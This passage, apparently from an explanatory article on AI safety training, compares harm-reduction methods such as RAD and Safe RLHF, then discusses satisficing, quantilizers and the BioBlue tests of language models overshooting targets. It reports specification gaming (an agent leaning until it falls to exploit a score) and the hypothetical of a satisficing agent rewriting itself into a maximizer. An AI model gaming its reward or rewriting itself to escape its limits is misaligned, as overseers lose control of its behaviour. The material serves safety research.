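|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

With CVaR weights, which emphasise the worst outputs, RAD cut the share of harmful answers to 3 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Safe RLHF. RAD also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the version with equal weights used it too and did no better than Safe RLHF. This suggests that the gain came from the CVaR weights. The equal-weights figure varied by 5 percentage points between runs, so the comparison isn't very precise.

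The CVaR model had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF, even though fewer of its answers were harmful. The two models did about equally well on HarmBench, where the CVaR model's small lead was within the variation between runs. Pushing the average lower apparently gave Safe RLHF no extra protection against HarmBench's hostile prompts, which counts against the argument that continued pressure builds a useful buffer.

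But easing the pressure on most outputs did not make the CVaR model more helpful. The reward model scored Safe RLHF's answers higher than the CVaR model's more than half the time, while the exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Lowering the worst tenth of scores by an average of 10 points may have needed a large multiplier, which would have made the harm penalty outweigh helpfulness whenever an answer came near that tenth.

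### Agents that stop at good enough

The idea of stopping at an acceptable level dates back to at least the 1950s, when the economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. AI safety researchers took up the idea because an agent that maximizes a flawed goal may go to extremes to gain a little more of it.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, objects that a satisficing agent has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer. His example is an agent that is satisfied once its expected number of paperclips reaches nine. A maximizer would produce at least as many on average, so if the satisficer can reach its target, it can do so by rewriting itself as a maximizer. This may be easier than working out a detailed plan.

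A reader's example shows that rewriting can even be the only way to reach the target. On a game show, the agent gets eight paperclips if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, it can take nine or turn them down and get ten. A satisficer with a target of nine would take the nine, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, below its target. A maximizer would turn down the nine to get ten, so it expects an average of nine. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

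Other readers replied that the problem comes from applying the target to the average. An agent that maximizes min(average number of paperclips, 9) can get its full score from a tiny chance of making an astronomical number. An agent that maximizes the average of min(number of paperclips, 9) gains nothing from any paperclip after the ninth. Similarly, levelling off the average harm score allows safety compensation, in which very safe outputs offset harmful ones, while levelling off each output's score removes the credit for that extra safety.

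Even the second agent has no positive reason to avoid becoming a maximizer. One reader suggested rewarding a target band instead. For example, the agent could get a reward of 1 if the expected total is between 8 and 11 and nothing otherwise, so a maximizer that overshot the band would get no reward. A band would not suit harm scores, because it would penalize very safe outputs.

Armstrong's objection has limited force against a rectified harm penalty. It concerns an agent that can rewrite itself or build another agent, whereas the penalty is part of a formula that developers use to adjust a model. The penalty also satisfices only on harm, while training still maximizes helpfulness. Maximizing helpfulness determines which of several acceptable options to choose, which satisficing alone leaves open, but it brings back the usual risks of maximizing a flawed score.

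Thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Peter Vamplew and others have studied for agents with several goals, makes that division of labour explicit. The agent compares its options on the most important goal first, but treats all options that meet a threshold on that goal as equal. It then uses the next goal to choose among them. For the question about cleaning products, the frank answer, the hedged answer and the refusal all meet the limit on harm, so the agent chooses the frank answer because it is the most helpful. It rejects the unsafe answer, however helpful that answer is. If every option exceeds the limit, the agent chooses the least harmful one, even if the harm is still severe.

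A rectified penalty gives the same choices as this ordering if its weight is large enough for the options. But the ordering is more sensitive to noise. If the cost model mistakenly scored the frank and hedged answers at +0.1, the ordering would choose the refusal, even though the frank answer is seven points more helpful. A rectified penalty with λ = 3 would subtract only 0.3 points from each, so the frank answer would still win.

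Some researchers want to drop maximization entirely. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a search for agents that don't use a utility function.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a form of satisficing that limits the damage from a wrong score. Her agent, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top share q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution when q is a tenth, and at most 100 times when q is a hundredth.

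The bound holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting model. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers is dangerous. If q is a tenth, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's answers is dangerous, even if the dangerous answers get the highest scores. Choosing the best of ten sampled answers gives the same bound, because an answer is at most ten times as likely to appear in ten samples as in one.

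A KL penalty does not guarantee this. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed score, extreme answers became ten million times as common despite the penalty.

Quantilizing also offers an answer to Armstrong's point that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice. If people rarely build maximizers, doing so will be rare in the base distribution, and a quantilizer can make it at most 1/q times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends heavily on the base distribution and behaves poorly when an agent acts repeatedly. If q is 0.1, for example, a particular sequence of three independent choices can become 1,000 times as likely.

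*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than copying people. If the score leaves out some harm that is never negative and averages k in human demonstrations, a quantilizer's average hidden harm is at most k/q. With k at 0.5 and q at 0.1, hidden harm could rise from 0.5 to 5, so quantilizing has the better guarantee only if it raises the average score by more than 4.5 points. If the hidden part of the reward could be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying has any guarantee.

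Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three tasks. A quantilizer using the top 1 per cent also did much better than copying the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

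*When to use quantilization* adds that if the score is completely flat, imitation is best, because moving away from the base distribution risks hidden harm and gains nothing. Likewise, if differences in harm among acceptable outputs don't matter, penalizing them moves the model away from its starting point for no benefit.

### Do language models stop at a target?

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue a goal that they should meet but not maximize. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, simple text simulations. At each step the model chose how much of a resource to consume, then saw the new state and its rewards. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps.

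In one simulation, two models each had to keep a single level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Each unit consumed earned one point. There was no penalty within ten units of the target, and beyond that the penalty was ten points for each unit of distance. This resembles a rectified penalty but applies on both sides of the target. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

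When a model had to control two independent levels, some runs started well but later went badly wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within a few units of its target but consumed more and more of the second resource, which ended 10,978 units above its target of 100. Near the end of that run, it consumed 315 units in a single step, which earned 315 points but incurred a penalty of more than 100,000.

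Another simulation let the models divide ten units at each step between two goals, each with diminishing returns. Both models often put all ten into one goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished with totals of 1,076 for one goal and 154 for the other. A hint to balance the goals improved results but didn't eliminate the failures.

The models lost points by running past the target, so a badly designed reward didn't cause these failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started copying their own recent actions, or that earlier training on simple sums of rewards had favoured maximizing one goal. They propose training with rewards that level off or have diminishing returns, but they trained no models themselves, so their tests don't show how a model trained that way would behave. In the tests, describing a target in a prompt didn't reliably make these two models stop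 at it. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate failures and didn't report how often each kind occurred.
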